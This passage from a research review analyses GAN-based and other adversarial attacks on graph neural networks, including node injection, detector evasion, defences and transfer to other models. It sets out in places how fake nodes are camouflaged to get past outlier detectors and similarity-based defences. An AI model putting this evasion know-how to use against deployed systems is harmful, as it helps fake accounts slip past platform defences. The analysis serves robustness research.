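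Neither test shows whether similarity training helps or hurts a working attack. A test of that would keep the attack discriminator at 10 steps while increasing the similarity discriminator's steps from zero. It would also need to keep the number of changed links constant, because an attack that changes more links would probably succeed more often.

### Removing parts of JANUS

*JANUS* reports the largest effect on graphs. Its local module is the optimal-transport loss, and its global module contains the discriminator and the latent codes. The paper gives success rates on Citeseer for an ordinary GCN and two defences: GNNGuard, which gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes, and FLAG, which trains the GNN on perturbed data.

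| Version | GCN | GNNGuard | FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full JANUS | 66.9% | 56.7% | 46.8% |
| Without local module | 58.3% | 49.7% | 43.2% |
| Without global module | 52.6% | 47.9% | 40.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |

Removing the global module weakened the attack on the GCN by 14.3 points. It also removed the latent codes, so the drop cannot be attributed to the discriminator alone. The codes train the generator to produce recognisably different fake nodes, and reinforcement learning depends on trying different actions, so the codes could have strengthened the attack even if the discriminator did nothing. The two parts also share most of one network, so removing either could affect how well the other trains.

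The effects of the two modules mostly add up, although the paper describes the modules as synergistic. Against the GCN, removing one weakens the attack by 8.6 points and removing the other weakens it by 14.3, which totals 22.9. Removing both weakens it by 23.7 points. The extra 0.8 points is small beside the standard deviation of 3.1 points that the paper reports for JANUS on Citeseer.

The version that uses only reinforcement learning is also a weak baseline. It reached 43.2%, while G²A2C reached 50.3% on the same graph without a GAN. Some of the 23.7-point gain may therefore come from fixing problems that a better reinforcement-learning attack would not have had.

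Removing the global module weakened the attack by 14.3 points against the undefended GCN, but by only 8.8 against GNNGuard and 6.1 against FLAG. These results rule out the explanation that the module works mainly by getting fake nodes past defences, since removing it should then have hurt most against the defended models.

### Smoother search or more realistic nodes

When the victim model has no defence, requiring fake nodes to look realistic only reduces the attacker's options, so a perfect search would do at least as well without a discriminator. Real searches are far from perfect, so a discriminator could still help by guiding them to better solutions.

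Wang and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind for the cases where Greedy-GAN did better. They observed that Greedy gets stuck more easily, for instance by repeatedly adding and dropping the same link, and that the discriminator's loss makes the optimisation smoother. This is plausible in general, since an extra loss term can push a search away from a choice that looks good only at first.

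However, the example fits the paper's own method poorly, because the published version of Greedy cannot drop links. Either the tested version was different or the example is wrong. The discriminator also receives only the nodes' features, so it could break such a cycle only indirectly, by changing the features that the link passes on.

*JANUS* instead argues that realism directly makes the attack stronger, because the realism losses lead the generator to more deceptive and effective fake nodes among those that resemble real data. Xiao and colleagues similarly suggest that AdvGAN may succeed because its images look closer to real ones.

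A discriminator could plausibly strengthen an attack on a graph by making fake nodes resemble real ones. A GCN has learned which features go with each class, so a fake paper that resembles a typical genetics paper should make the GCN more likely to classify its neighbours as genetics. TIRBA's results fit this idea, since the attack moves a fake node's features towards the average of a wrong class. But TIRBA does this without a discriminator, and a discriminator that only separates real nodes from fake ones does not favour any particular class.

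Other evidence suggests that realism can weaken an attack. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used only the outlier detector to shape the triggers for their backdoor attack, it succeeded less often than the two earlier attacks, whose unusual triggers were easier to memorise.

The attack needed another loss to make up for this. It trains the generator to give nodes that carry a trigger internal representations similar to each other and to those of the chosen class. With this loss and extra weight on difficult targets, the attack reached 96.7% on Cora without a defence, compared with 95.1% and 91.6% for the earlier attacks. However, a backdoor trigger has to be easy for the model to learn during training, so the result may not apply to attacks such as JANUS, which target models that are already trained.

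Adding CANA had mixed effects on attacks against already trained models. Tao and colleagues tested three attacks with and without CANA on three graphs. Against FLAG, a defense that does not remove suspicious nodes, CANA increased errors in four of the nine cases and reduced them in five. For G-NIA, errors rose from 23.0% to 36.4% on Reddit but fell from 52.9% to 44.2% on the computer science papers. CANA also adds a diversity loss, so these differences may not come from the discriminator alone.

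A discriminator might also strengthen an attack by reducing overfitting, though only if the attack uses a trained generator. Such a generator can learn changes that work on its training images but less well on new ones, and a discriminator might discourage changes that depend on quirks of the training set. This could explain why AdvGAN gained from its discriminator while Greedy-GAN, which optimises directly for the nodes it attacks, did not. Success rates on AdvGAN's training images would help test this, but Xiao and colleagues do not report them separately.

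### An experiment to separate the explanations

JANUS would be a good attack to test because its reported effect is large. The experiment should first separate the effect of the discriminator from that of the latent codes by running JANUS with both, with each alone, and with neither. If the discriminator still raises the success rate, the next step is to test whether realism is the reason.

One way to test this is to keep the discriminator but replace its real nodes with nodes that have the usual number of words, with the words chosen at random. The generator would then get an extra loss of the same form, but one that pulls it towards unrealistic nodes. The optimal-transport loss would have to be turned off in every version, since it also rewards realism.

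| Version | Prediction if smoothing helps | Prediction if realism helps |
|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | Baseline | Baseline |
| Discriminator with real nodes as examples | Stronger | Stronger |
| Discriminator with random nodes as examples | Stronger | No stronger |

All versions would need the same budget of fake nodes and links, the same number of queries to the victim, and separately tuned loss weights. The two discriminators' gradients should also be about equally large, or an effect of gradient size could be mistaken for an effect of realism. Several training runs on more than one graph would show whether the differences between versions are larger than chance would produce. The main victim should have no defence, so that any gain cannot come from evading a defence.

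Another useful test would be to give the version without a discriminator many more queries and restarts. If it then performs as well as the version with one, the discriminator saves the attacker search time but does not make a stronger attack possible.

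## Whether GAN-made changes to a graph escape detection and defences

In published tests, outlier detectors are much worse at detecting fake nodes from GAN-based attacks than nodes from attacks that ignore realism. GAN-based attacks also cause more errors in most tests on defended GNNs. But none of the detectors had been trained on GAN-made nodes, and nobody had adapted the main defences to these attacks, so a defender who knew the attack could probably do better.

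### How to measure an unnoticeable change

People can't judge a large graph by eye, as they judged AdvGAN's photographs, so graph researchers use numerical substitutes.

Researchers usually try to keep an attack unnoticeable by limiting the number of links it can change. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) that most nodes in real graphs have few links, so even a small limit can let an attacker cut a node off from all its neighbours. In the citation graph Cora, six changes are a tiny share of the 5,429 links, but enough to delete a typical paper's four links and add two new ones.

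Nettack's test of link counts catches some of these changes, but an attacker can pass it and still rewire the whole graph. Suppose node A is linked to B, and C is linked to D. If the attacker replaces those links with A–D and C–B, each node keeps the same number of links. Gosch and colleagues note that repeating this swap can replace every link without changing the distribution of link counts.

Fake nodes can also stand out if they all have the same number of links. *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by giving each fake node the link count of a randomly chosen real node, capped at twice the average. Despite its name, GANI uses a genetic algorithm, not a GAN.

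Other measures compare a node with its neighbours. Chen and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity between a GCN's learned representations of two nodes, which is 1 when the representations point in the same direction. In the four graphs they examined, more than 90% of linked pairs scored above 0.8. GraphAttacker therefore keeps the change in the target's average similarity to its neighbours below about 5%. If the average starts at 0.95, it may fall to 0.92 but not to 0.85.

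Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a class, measured for each node as the fraction of its neighbours that are in its class. Fang and colleagues report averages of 0.88 for Cora and 0.91 for Citeseer. If a node has four neighbours, all of its own class, linking it to one fake node of another class lowers its homophily from 1 to 0.8. When several choices of links cause equally many errors, GANI picks the one that lowers homophily most, so its fake nodes have normal link counts but abnormal neighbours.

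Two other methods try to preserve homophily without needing a discriminator. HAO, an add-on for node injection attacks, rewards similarity between a fake node and its neighbours. The attack in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) starts with the target's own features and changes them only within a fixed range.

Tao and colleagues also measure how far a node's features are from those of the nearest real node. They report these average distances for G-NIA, alone and with each of two add-ons:

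| Graph | Real nodes | G-NIA | With HAO | With CANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 0.73 | 23.44 | 9.63 | 1.46 |
| Reddit | 0.85 | 17.05 | 8.79 | 1.09 |
| Computer science papers | 0.35 | 3.89 | 3.41 | 0.55 |

CANA, which has a discriminator, brings the fake nodes much closer to real ones, but they are still 1.3 to 2 times as far from their nearest real node as real nodes are. An attacker could also game this measure, because an exact copy of a real node would have a distance of zero, a better score than a real node's, even if the copy were somewhere it didn't belong.

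Tao and colleagues adapted the Fréchet distance, which is used for images, to include the links between nodes. Their version, GraphFD, compares the average and spread of the representations of fake nodes' neighbourhoods with those of real nodes' neighbourhoods. On the computer science papers, CANA cut G-NIA's distance to the nearest real node by 86% but its GraphFD by only 31%, so how well an attack blends in depends on the measure.

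### Changes within the budget that alter the true label

Researchers who report an attack's success rate assume that the target's true label stays the same. Gosch and colleagues tested this assumption on artificial graphs, for which they chose the probability of a link within a class and between classes. These probabilities let them work out the best possible classifier, which always picks the more likely class. They call a changed graph adversarial only if the GNN was right before the change and the change alters the GNN's answer but not the best classifier's.

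Suppose links within a class are four times as likely as links between classes, and the target's features don't favour either class. A target with three neighbours in class A has odds of about $4^3 = 64$ to 1 of belonging to A. If the attacker adds links to four nodes in class B, the odds become $4^{3-4}$, or 1 to 4, so B is now the more likely class. Switching to B is then the correct inference from the evidence, but an ordinary test would count it as a successful attack. Nettack's usual budget would allow five changes to this target, one more than the attacker needs.

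For most nodes in the artificial graphs that Gosch and colleagues used, a large share of the changes allowed by the usual budgets altered which class was more likely. Every GNN they tested made the mistake of keeping its original answer after such changes, which they call over-robustness. An ordinary test would count this mistake as successful resistance to an attack.

The exact results depend on knowing how the graph was made, although Gosch and colleagues saw similar patterns on real graphs. The objection is weaker for citation graphs, where a paper's own words determine its subject, than for graphs whose classes depend on links. It also matters more for attacks with large budgets, such as Greedy-GAN, than for JANUS, which uses one link per target. In the example above, if a target with three class A neighbours gained one link to class B, the odds would still be 16 to 1 that it belongs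 to A.

### Tests with detectors

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to spot fake nodes by their features, then tested it on nodes from Greedy and Greedy-GAN. They report F1 scores, on which a perfect detector gets 1. The score combines the share of flagged nodes that are fake with the share of fake nodes that the classifier flags.

| Graph and GCN version attacked | Greedy | Greedy-GAN |
|---|---|---|
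| Cora, plain average | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Cora, standard | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Citeseer, plain average | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Citeseer, standard | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The discriminator made the nodes harder to spot in all four cases. However, the classifier was trained on randomly generated nodes, so its lower scores show that Greedy-GAN's nodes look less like random ones. A classifier trained on Greedy-GAN's own nodes might still find them easily.

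The discriminator had little effect on the graph's structure, since it receives only features. Cora has 78 pieces with no links between them, and fake nodes can join these pieces. After the attacks on 100 nodes, between 70 and 72 pieces remained, with or without the discriminator.

Jiang and colleagues tested GAFNC's nodes with COPOD, an outlier detector that looks for extreme feature values and needs no examples of fake nodes. It caught all the fake nodes with random features but only 12% of GAFNC's. Alongside the 12%, Jiang and colleagues do not give the share of real nodes that COPOD flags, which is needed to interpret the result. If COPOD flags 12% of real nodes, GAFNC's nodes are no more likely to be flagged than real ones, but if it flags 1%, they are twelve times as likely.

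GAFNC can also hide an attack by keeping its fake nodes away from the target. In one example on Cora, it placed two fake nodes two and three links away from the target. The GCN misclassified the target but still classified its immediate neighbours correctly, so a defender who checked only those neighbours would find nothing wrong. There is no figure for how often such an attack works.

CANA faced the widest set of detectors. Tao and colleagues used five outlier detectors, including COPOD, and gave them representations of each node's neighbourhood so that they could use links as well as features. On the Amazon graph, the detectors caught 98% of G-NIA's nodes on average, and 91% when G-NIA used HAO. Tao and colleagues then removed the flagged nodes and measured the share of targets that the GNN misclassified. Each range covers the five detectors:

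| Graph | No attack | G-NIA | G-NIA with CANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 24.9–25.5% | 21.3–24.7% | 55.5–57.3% |
| Reddit | 9.2–9.3% | 8.2% | 45.2–50.6% |
| Computer science papers | 29.9–30.3% | 28.5–30.4% | 32.9–35.0% |

Without CANA, removing outliers made G-NIA useless on all three graphs. With CANA, the attack still worked well on the two smaller graphs but added only a few points on the graph of computer science papers.

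It is less clear how much of this comes from the discriminator. Giving the discriminator more weight steadily improved GraphFD, which suggests that it does make the nodes more realistic. The misclassification rate rose at first, then fell when the weight became too large. The paper's text gives average misclassification rates of 50.9% for full CANA, 48.9% without the discriminator's loss and 33.7% without the diversity loss, but concludes that the discriminator's loss matters more. Either the conclusion is wrong or the last two figures are swapped.

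The test of JANUS used an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats nodes as outliers if only a few splits separate them from the rest. *JANUS* reports the detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fake node as more suspicious than a random real one. On the Amazon graph, the AUC was 0.48 for JANUS, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.90 for TDGIA with HAO.

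That rival is easy to beat because HAO made TDGIA's nodes less realistic. In tests by Tao and colleagues on the same graph, HAO raised the nodes' distance to the nearest real node from 3.5 to 10.9, while CANA lowered it to 1.5. TDGIA with CANA would therefore have been a harder rival in the isolation forest test. JANUS beat all its rivals on distance to the nearest real node and on similarity to neighbours, but its optimal-transport loss already rewards that kind of closeness. The isolation forest is better evidence because JANUS did not train against it.

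### How defences change the attacker's choice

GNNGuard reduces the weight of links between dissimilar nodes and removes the least plausible ones. Consider the earlier averaging example, in which the target and its one real neighbour have the value 1 and the class changes when the average falls below 0.5. Suppose a similarity-based defence gives a fake node of value 0 a weight of 0.1 and one of value 0.4 a weight of 0.6, while the target and its real neighbour keep a weight of 1. The number of fake nodes needed is:

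| Value of each fake node | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 17 |

The more similar fake node is the stronger choice only when the defence is used. This depends on how little weight the defence gives to dissimilar nodes. If nodes with a similarity of 0 had a weight of 0.2, the attacker would need only 11 of them and could ignore similarity.

GraphAttacker's results show the same reversal. The table gives its success rates against a GCN with and without its similarity limit. The version with the limit must also pass the link-count test.

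| Graph | No defence, no limit | No defence, limit | GNNGuard, no limit | GNNGuard, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.4% | 78.3% | 54.1% | 68.5% |
| Citeseer | 98.5% | 81.1% | 43.8% | 63.7% |
| PubMed | 98.6% | 66.4% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Political blogs | 90.0% | 51.3% | 42.7% | 44.4% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the large drop on the undefended political blogs to the clear separation between the two classes, since few blogs closely resemble any in the other class. Against GNNGuard, the version with the similarity limit did better on all four graphs. This is good evidence that keeping neighbours similar helps against GNNGuard, but the benefit comes from a fixed limit, not GraphAttacker's discriminator. IG-JSMA, a direct attack, fell from 97.6% to 24.5% on Cora under GNNGuard, but it had no similarity limit, and a fairer comparison would give it the same limit.

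HAO is further evidence that a simple rule can work when it matches the defence. On Reddit, PGD with HAO caused 52.2% misclassification against GNNGuard, compared with 34.8% for PGD with CANA. With TDGIA as the underlying attack, the figures were 50.5% and 25.8%. HAO directly raises the similarity that GNNGuard checks, while CANA uses a discriminator to make neighbourhoods resemble real ones in general. CANA did better against all five outlier detectors in these comparisons. HAO's advantage was also inconsistent, as it fell behind CANA with G-NIA on the same graph.

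Jaccard, an older defence, removes links between nodes that have few words in common. The Jaccard similarity of two papers is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words across both. If each has 20 words and they share 4, the similarity is 4/36, or 0.11. Fang and colleagues used their attack, GANI, to add 5% fake nodes to Cora, then retrained the models. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.3% for an ordinary GCN, and from 83.6% to 78.4% for one with the Jaccard defence. The defence therefore prevented only about one percentage point of the loss, although GANI has no discriminator.

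GANI's fake nodes may still be easy to detect because many of them could have identical features. GANI chooses a class at random for each fake node and gives the node that class's most common words. As described, this gives all fake nodes in the same class the same features. The test on Cora added about 124 fake nodes across seven classes, or roughly 18 identical nodes per class on average. Fang and colleagues suggest adding some randomness, and CANA's diversity loss addresses the same problem.

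### JANUS against defended models

*JANUS* compares its attack with three versions of TDGIA against GNNGuard and FLAG. The table shows misclassification rates:

| Graph and defence | TDGIA | With CANA | With HAO | JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, GNNGuard | 45.8% | 48.9% | 49.6% | 60.4% |
| Citeseer, FLAG | 43.7% | 44.0% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Amazon products, GNNGuard | 80.5% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 93.2% |
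| Amazon products, FLAG | 75.7% | 82.2% | 87.3% | 98.1% |

JANUS had the highest success rate in every test, with a lead of 2.3 to 10.8 points. Only the GNNGuard results help show whether the fake nodes look suspicious. FLAG makes the GNN more robust by adding small harmful perturbations to node features during training, so a high success rate against it shows only that the attack is strong.

The attack on Citeseer added 1,000 fake nodes with two links each, which increased the number of nodes by 30% and links by 42%. A defender could notice this growth without examining individual nodes. JANUS's main test had a much smaller budget but attacked an undefended GCN, so it doesn't show how well a small attack would work against these defences.

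The rates also depend heavily on the test conditions. Tao and colleagues tested TDGIA with CANA on the same Amazon graph with the same number of fake nodes, but found 30.6% misclassification against GNNGuard, where *JANUS* reports 84.1%. Tao and colleagues allowed up to three links per fake node instead of seven, which may explain much of the gap. Since the rate for one attack differed by more than 50 points between the two papers, it would be unwise to read much into JANUS's lead of 2.3 points.

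### Detectors and defences adapted to the attack

A fair test of a defence assumes that the attacker knows about it and plans around it. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) tested seven popular graph defences this way, with a custom attack for each. All seven were less robust than their developers had reported, and an undefended GCN did better than some of them. The altered graphs from these attacks can serve as a first check for new defences, although passing doesn't prove that a defence would withstand an attack designed for it.

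*GPromptShield* (2026) explains why such attacks succeed. Most graph defences look for one property that separates malicious links from ordinary ones, such as low similarity between the linked nodes. Once attackers know which property the defence uses, they can constrain their changes to avoid it, as GraphAttacker does with its similarity limit. The paper proposes training a detector on attack-generated links instead, so that it can learn any difference from the original links. This detector resembles a GAN's discriminator, except that the defender controls it. The method concerns links, so it would need separate tests on fake nodes.

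In the tests of fake nodes, the defender did not have this advantage. Greedy-GAN's detector had trained on random nodes, and the outlier detectors used against GAFNC, CANA and JANUS needed no fake examples. A real defender might have some, especially after catching part of an attack. Tao and colleagues suggest that attackers first add 1% of their fake nodes without camouflage, to find out whether the system has a defence. If the system catches those nodes, its owner gains examples to learn from, though they may differ from the camouflaged nodes that follow.

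Chen and colleagues came closest to testing a defender who knows the attack. Their method, GraphAttacker, changes links and features instead of adding nodes. For each attack they compared, they generated ten altered examples per target, retrained the GCN on them and attacked it again. On Cora, GraphAttacker's success rate fell from 98.4% to 66.4%, while Nettack's fell from 91.0% to 36.5% and SGA's from 94.7% to 46.2%. They attribute GraphAttacker's smaller drop to its more varied examples, which leave the retrained model less prepared for the next one. GraphAttacker's 20 tries per target probably helped too. The retrained GCN learned only to classify the targets correctly, so the test does not show how easily a detector could learn to recognise the changes.

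A direct test of whether fake nodes escape detection would train a new detector on some of a generator's output and measure how well it recognises the rest. The test should also measure how many real nodes the detector flags by mistake, since a platform can't remove many genuine users to catch a few fake accounts. The attacker should then retrain the generator against the new detector. If the generator could escape detection again only by causing far fewer errors in the target model, the detector would have reduced the threat even without catching every fake node.

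## Whether a trained generator works on nodes, graphs and models it has not seen

On images, AdvGAN's main practical advantage is that the attacker trains the generator once and can then alter any new image in a single pass. Some graph generators can do the same for new nodes in the graph they were trained on, but the clearest results come from generators trained without a discriminator. For node classification, nobody appears to have trained a GAN-based attack on one graph and tested it on another. When the attack is used on a different kind of model from the one it was trained against, its success rate ranges from almost 100% to not much above the model's error rate without an attack.

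### New nodes in the same graph

Bose and colleagues tested GALVN, their generator that perturbs node features, on nodes it had not trained on. These test nodes made up about 80% of each graph. The table gives success rates when GALVN changed the target's own features:

| Version | Cora, training | Cora, test | Citeseer, training | Citeseer, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With random code | 88% | 91% | 81% | 82% |
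| Without random code | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |

The full version did slightly better on test nodes than on training nodes, perhaps because the GCN had trained on the training nodes' labels and was more confident about those nodes. The version without a random code did 7 to 8 points worse on test nodes than on training nodes, a sign of mild overfitting, but its test rates were still higher than the full version's.

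Drawing new random codes also helps on test nodes. Bose and colleagues report improvements of 36% on Cora and 61% on Citeseer when they draw up to 100 new codes for each failure. If these are again percentages of the failures, success rises to about 94% on Cora and 93% on Citeseer, about the same as the version with no random code, which gets only one try. The attacker must also check each try against the victim model, which requires querying it or having a copy of it.

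The victim was a one-layer GCN, which makes success on new nodes much easier. With only one layer, the model's class scores are linear in the features. If the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the features of node $i$, the lead of the true class $y$ over another class $k$ changes by

$$\frac{1}{d_i}\,\delta\,(W_y - W_k)$$

where $d_i$ is the node's link count, including its link to itself, and $W_y$ and $W_k$ are the GCN's weights for the two classes. The node's own features do not appear in this expression. A perturbation that lowers the lead for one genetics paper therefore lowers it for every genetics paper, although a paper with 20 links needs a change four times as large as one with 5. The generator could do well on new nodes by learning one good perturbation for each pair of classes. A GCN with two layers is not linear, so the same perturbation may not work on every node.

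G-NIA, which generates one fake node per target, provides a harder test. Tao and colleagues trained and tuned it on 80% of the nodes and attacked the other 20%. On these unseen nodes, its success rates were 85.6% to 99.9%, almost equal to those of direct optimisation. They also used a single fake node to attack each group of three nearby targets. The test groups shared no nodes with the training groups, and G-NIA made the GCN misclassify 92.6% of the targets on Reddit, 95.4% on the Amazon products graph and 63.5% on Citeseer. So a trained generator can learn an attack that works on unseen nodes in the same graph.

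An attack can be reused on new nodes without a generator. *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Zang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) searched for a few existing nodes, called anchors, that can mislead a GCN about almost any target. To attack a target, the attacker adds a link between it and each anchor, or deletes the link if one already exists. The search used 140 training nodes in Cora and found about eight anchors on average, which fooled the GCN on 84.2% of 1,000 test nodes. Nettack, which optimises the attack separately for each target, reached 86.1% with a similar number of links.

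The anchors work because nearly all of them belong to the same class, so linking them to a target pulls it towards that class. In the Cora experiments, the attack succeeded on 96.5% of targets from other classes but on none from the anchors' own class. The attacker also has to control the anchors' links, which is harder than opening new accounts.

Reusing the same anchors makes the attack easier to defend against. When Chen and colleagues retrained a GCN on examples of this attack on Cora, the attack's success rate fell from 84.7% to 12.4%, a much larger drop than GraphAttacker's. A reusable generator could have the same weakness if it produces similar fake nodes for every target.

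Most attacks with a discriminator do not reuse a trained generator. GraphAttacker trains again for each target, and Greedy-GAN has no generator. JANUS's generator takes the target's surroundings as input, so it could in principle attack new nodes, but *JANUS* gives no separate results for targets the generator had not trained on. G-NIA with CANA's discriminator is the most promising combination, because it should keep G-NIA's speed on new nodes.

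### A new graph

Testing a generator on new nodes does not show whether it works on a new graph. In Cora, the test papers are part of the graph during training, and their words and links can affect the results for the training papers. An attacker who trains on one social network and attacks another has no such information about the second network, which may also have different typical link counts, topics and classes.

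Whether a generator can run on a new graph depends on its design. GAFNC's edge mask stores a number for every possible link of its fake nodes, so it cannot be used on a graph with different nodes. G-NIA's networks are not tied to particular nodes, but they output a fixed list of features. A generator trained on Cora outputs 1,433 features, while a Citeseer paper has 3,703, and the two lists stand for different words. The easiest case would be a later version of the same graph, such as a citation database with a new year of papers, because the features and classes stay the same. Tao and colleagues did not test G-NIA this way.

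*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) is the nearest test of this kind, though it does not involve a GAN. It studies models that work on many graphs by turning the text of every node into the same kind of numerical representation, which removes the problem of mismatched word lists. The paper reports that a single perturbation made on one citation graph worked on some targets and not on others. A generator that outputs changes in such a shared space could at least run on a new graph, but its success might be just as uneven.

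In graph classification, by contrast, an ordinary test set already consists of new graphs. The malware generator VGAE-MalGAN and GraphAttacker both attack graph classifiers. GraphAttacker succeeded on 84.3% of its targets in a set of protein graphs when it could change both links and features, but it trains on each target graph, so this result doesn't show whether a trained generator can be reused.

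### A different victim model

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture has to hope that examples made against a surrogate transfer. Chen and colleagues tested GraphAttacker's examples on DeepWalk and LINE, two older methods that represent each node by numbers learned from the links alone. A separate classifier then uses these numbers to predict the label. The table compares GraphAttacker with DICE, the crude random attack:

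| Graph | GraphAttacker, DeepWalk | GraphAttacker, LINE | DICE, DeepWalk | DICE, LINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 96.0% | 96.8% | 91.8% | 85.5% |
| Citeseer | 97.1% | 97.5% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| PubMed | 97.7% | 97.2% | 51.0% | 59.7% |
| Political blogs | 87.5% | 88.5% | 64.5% | 66.7% |

GraphAttacker's success rates against the new victim models are close to its rates against a GCN, but on Cora and Citeseer this is weak evidence of a strong attack. DICE fooled a GCN on only 52.4% of Cora targets but DeepWalk on 91.8%, so DeepWalk was easy to mislead there. The PubMed results are more convincing because DICE did much worse on that dataset. Even so, the direct attack IG-JSMA came within 1.3 points of GraphAttacker in six of the eight tests and within about 2 points in the other two, LINE on Cora and DeepWalk on the political blogs. GraphAttacker also had 20 tries per target. If each try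 was checked against the new victim, the attacker needed to query that model, and the result is not pure transfer.

G-NIA's tests are stricter because the attacker had no access to the victim model's outputs. Tao and colleagues trained the generator against a GCN, then used its fake nodes to attack two other GNNs: a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and APPNP, which spreads information over more than two links.

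| Graph | GAT, no attack | GAT, G-NIA | APPNP, no attack | APPNP, G-NIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 8.5% | 94.6% | 6.7% | 99.9% |
| Amazon products | 24.3% | 95.0% | 18.6% | 99.1% |
| Citeseer | 21.1% | 36.5% | 19.9% | 28.9% |

The attack transferred almost perfectly on two graphs but poorly on the third, Citeseer. Part of the reason is that APPNP is hard to attack there with one fake node, since even a generator trained directly against it reached only 41.5%. This does not explain the poor transfer to GAT, because a generator trained directly against GAT reached 73.7%, twice the rate of the one trained against a GCN.

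The type of feature probably matters more. Reddit and the Amazon graph have continuous features, so a fake node can take extreme values that would sway almost any GNN. In CANA's tests on these graphs, G-NIA's fake nodes were at least 20 times as far from their nearest real node as real nodes were. On Citeseer, the generator can only choose a limited number of whole words. High transfer may therefore come partly from fake nodes that are easy to detect, and using a discriminator to make them realistic could reduce transfer.

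*JANUS* reports much lower misclassification rates for G-NIA on graphs with whole-word features, even though the victim was a GCN. With a separately trained GCN as surrogate, G-NIA raised misclassification only from 19.1% to 24.5% on Cora and from 25.1% to 40.5% on Citeseer. The data splits also differed from those in the original tests, so the surrogate may not fully explain the lower rates. JANUS avoids a mismatch between surrogate and victim by training on the victim's own outputs, but this takes many queries to each new victim.

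Recent work on other attacks gives reasons why transfer might succeed or fail. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* splits the best feature perturbation into two factors. One depends only on the nodes' link counts, which are the same for every model, and the other depends on the weights a model has learned for the features. Transfer should therefore succeed to the extent that models share those weights. On a version of Cora, perturbations made against a GCN cut its accuracy by 57.4 points and the accuracy of four other architectures by 56.0 to 58.3 points. These perturbations can change features by fractional amounts, so the test is easier than G-NIA's on Citeseer.

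*Attack by Unlearning* (2026) also found that an attack built with a two-layer GCN as surrogate transferred well to other models. The attack takes effect after the model's owner removes the influence of some training data from it. It harmed GAT even more than GCN, reducing GAT's accuracy on Cora to nearly the level of guessing.

Backdoor attacks did worse. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) found that they often fail when the attack scenario changes, and attributed this to reliance on one way of training the victim model and to overly simple trigger generators. A generator's success may therefore depend on the victim's training method as well as its architecture.

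A fairer test would also choose the victims and targets more carefully. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* uses the same surrogate for every victim, tunes both models, and includes well-connected nodes among the targets. It counts only targets the victim classified correctly before the attack. With one changed link on Cora, six established attacks fooled a trained GCN on 26% to 32% of targets and the GNNGuard defence on 7% to 8%. None of these attacks uses a GAN, so it is unknown how GraphAttacker or JANUS would perform under the same rules.

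### Graph transformers

The largest gap in the evidence on transfer concerns graph transformers. Many of them let each node draw on every other node, not only on its neighbours as in a GCN. They get information about the links from extra inputs, such as a node's link count or the length of the shortest path between two nodes. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* that standard gradient attacks on GNNs cannot be applied directly to these models, because the extra inputs change in whole-number steps.

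The attack interpolates between the values the transformer has learned for whole numbers of links. If it adds 0.3 of a link to a node that has two, for example, it combines 70% of the values for nodes with two links with 30% of the values for nodes with three. The model's output then changes smoothly with the links, so the attacker can compute a gradient. In tests on graphs of how news stories spread, fake nodes that changed 2% of the links could halve a transformer's accuracy.

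These white-box attacks were designed for each architecture and did not use a GAN. They show that graph transformers can be fragile, but not that a fake node made to fool a GCN would also fool a graph transformer. No published work appears to have tested a GAN-based attack on a graph transformer. A generator like G-NIA could be trained against the smoothed version of the model, and JANUS's method would not need a gradient.

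### Training cost and graph size

The attacks differ in how much work they need before they can attack the first target and how much of that work they repeat for each new target. An epoch, which is one round of training, varies in length between methods.

| Attack | Largest graph in its tests | Training | Work for a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GALVN | About 3,300 nodes | 200 epochs | One pass |
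| G-NIA | 10,494 nodes | Up to 2,000 epochs | One pass |
| JANUS | 19,717 nodes | Up to 10,000 epochs | Not reported separately |
| GraphAttacker | 19,717 nodes | Repeated for each target | New training |
| Greedy-GAN | About 3,300 nodes | No generator | New search |

GraphAttacker's memory use grows quickly with the size of the graph because its similarity discriminator takes the whole adjacency matrix as one long list. With 64 units in its first layer, the discriminator would need about 25 billion weights for all of PubMed, or roughly 100 GB of memory, and Chen and colleagues used a 12 GB graphics card. For a subgraph of 1,000 nodes, the same layer needs a manageable 64 million weights. Cutting out a subgraph makes the attack possible on PubMed, but the attacker still has to train again for every target.

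Greedy-GAN has no such layer, but at each step it scores every possible link between the fake nodes and the rest of the graph. Wang and colleagues calculate that this computation grows with the number of real nodes multiplied by the number of fake nodes. G-NIA scores only the target and its neighbours as places to attach the fake node, so its output does not grow with the graph.

Tao and colleagues used small samples of Reddit and the Amazon graph because some of the victim GNNs were hard to run on more than 200,000 nodes. Sampling also makes the targets easier to attack. The Reddit sample averages 3.7 links per node, compared with about 100 in the full graph of 232,965 posts that Wang and colleagues used. One fake neighbour among four changes an average far more than one among a hundred, so G-NIA's 99.9% success rate may not hold on the full graph.

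Wang and colleagues' fake nodes worked on the full graph, but the victim model samples only some of each node's neighbours, and the attack had no trained generator. The largest graph in the tests of GAN-based attacks described here is CANA's, with 169,343 papers, and G-NIA with CANA gained little on it. Researchers have run direct attacks on graphs with more than 100 million nodes.
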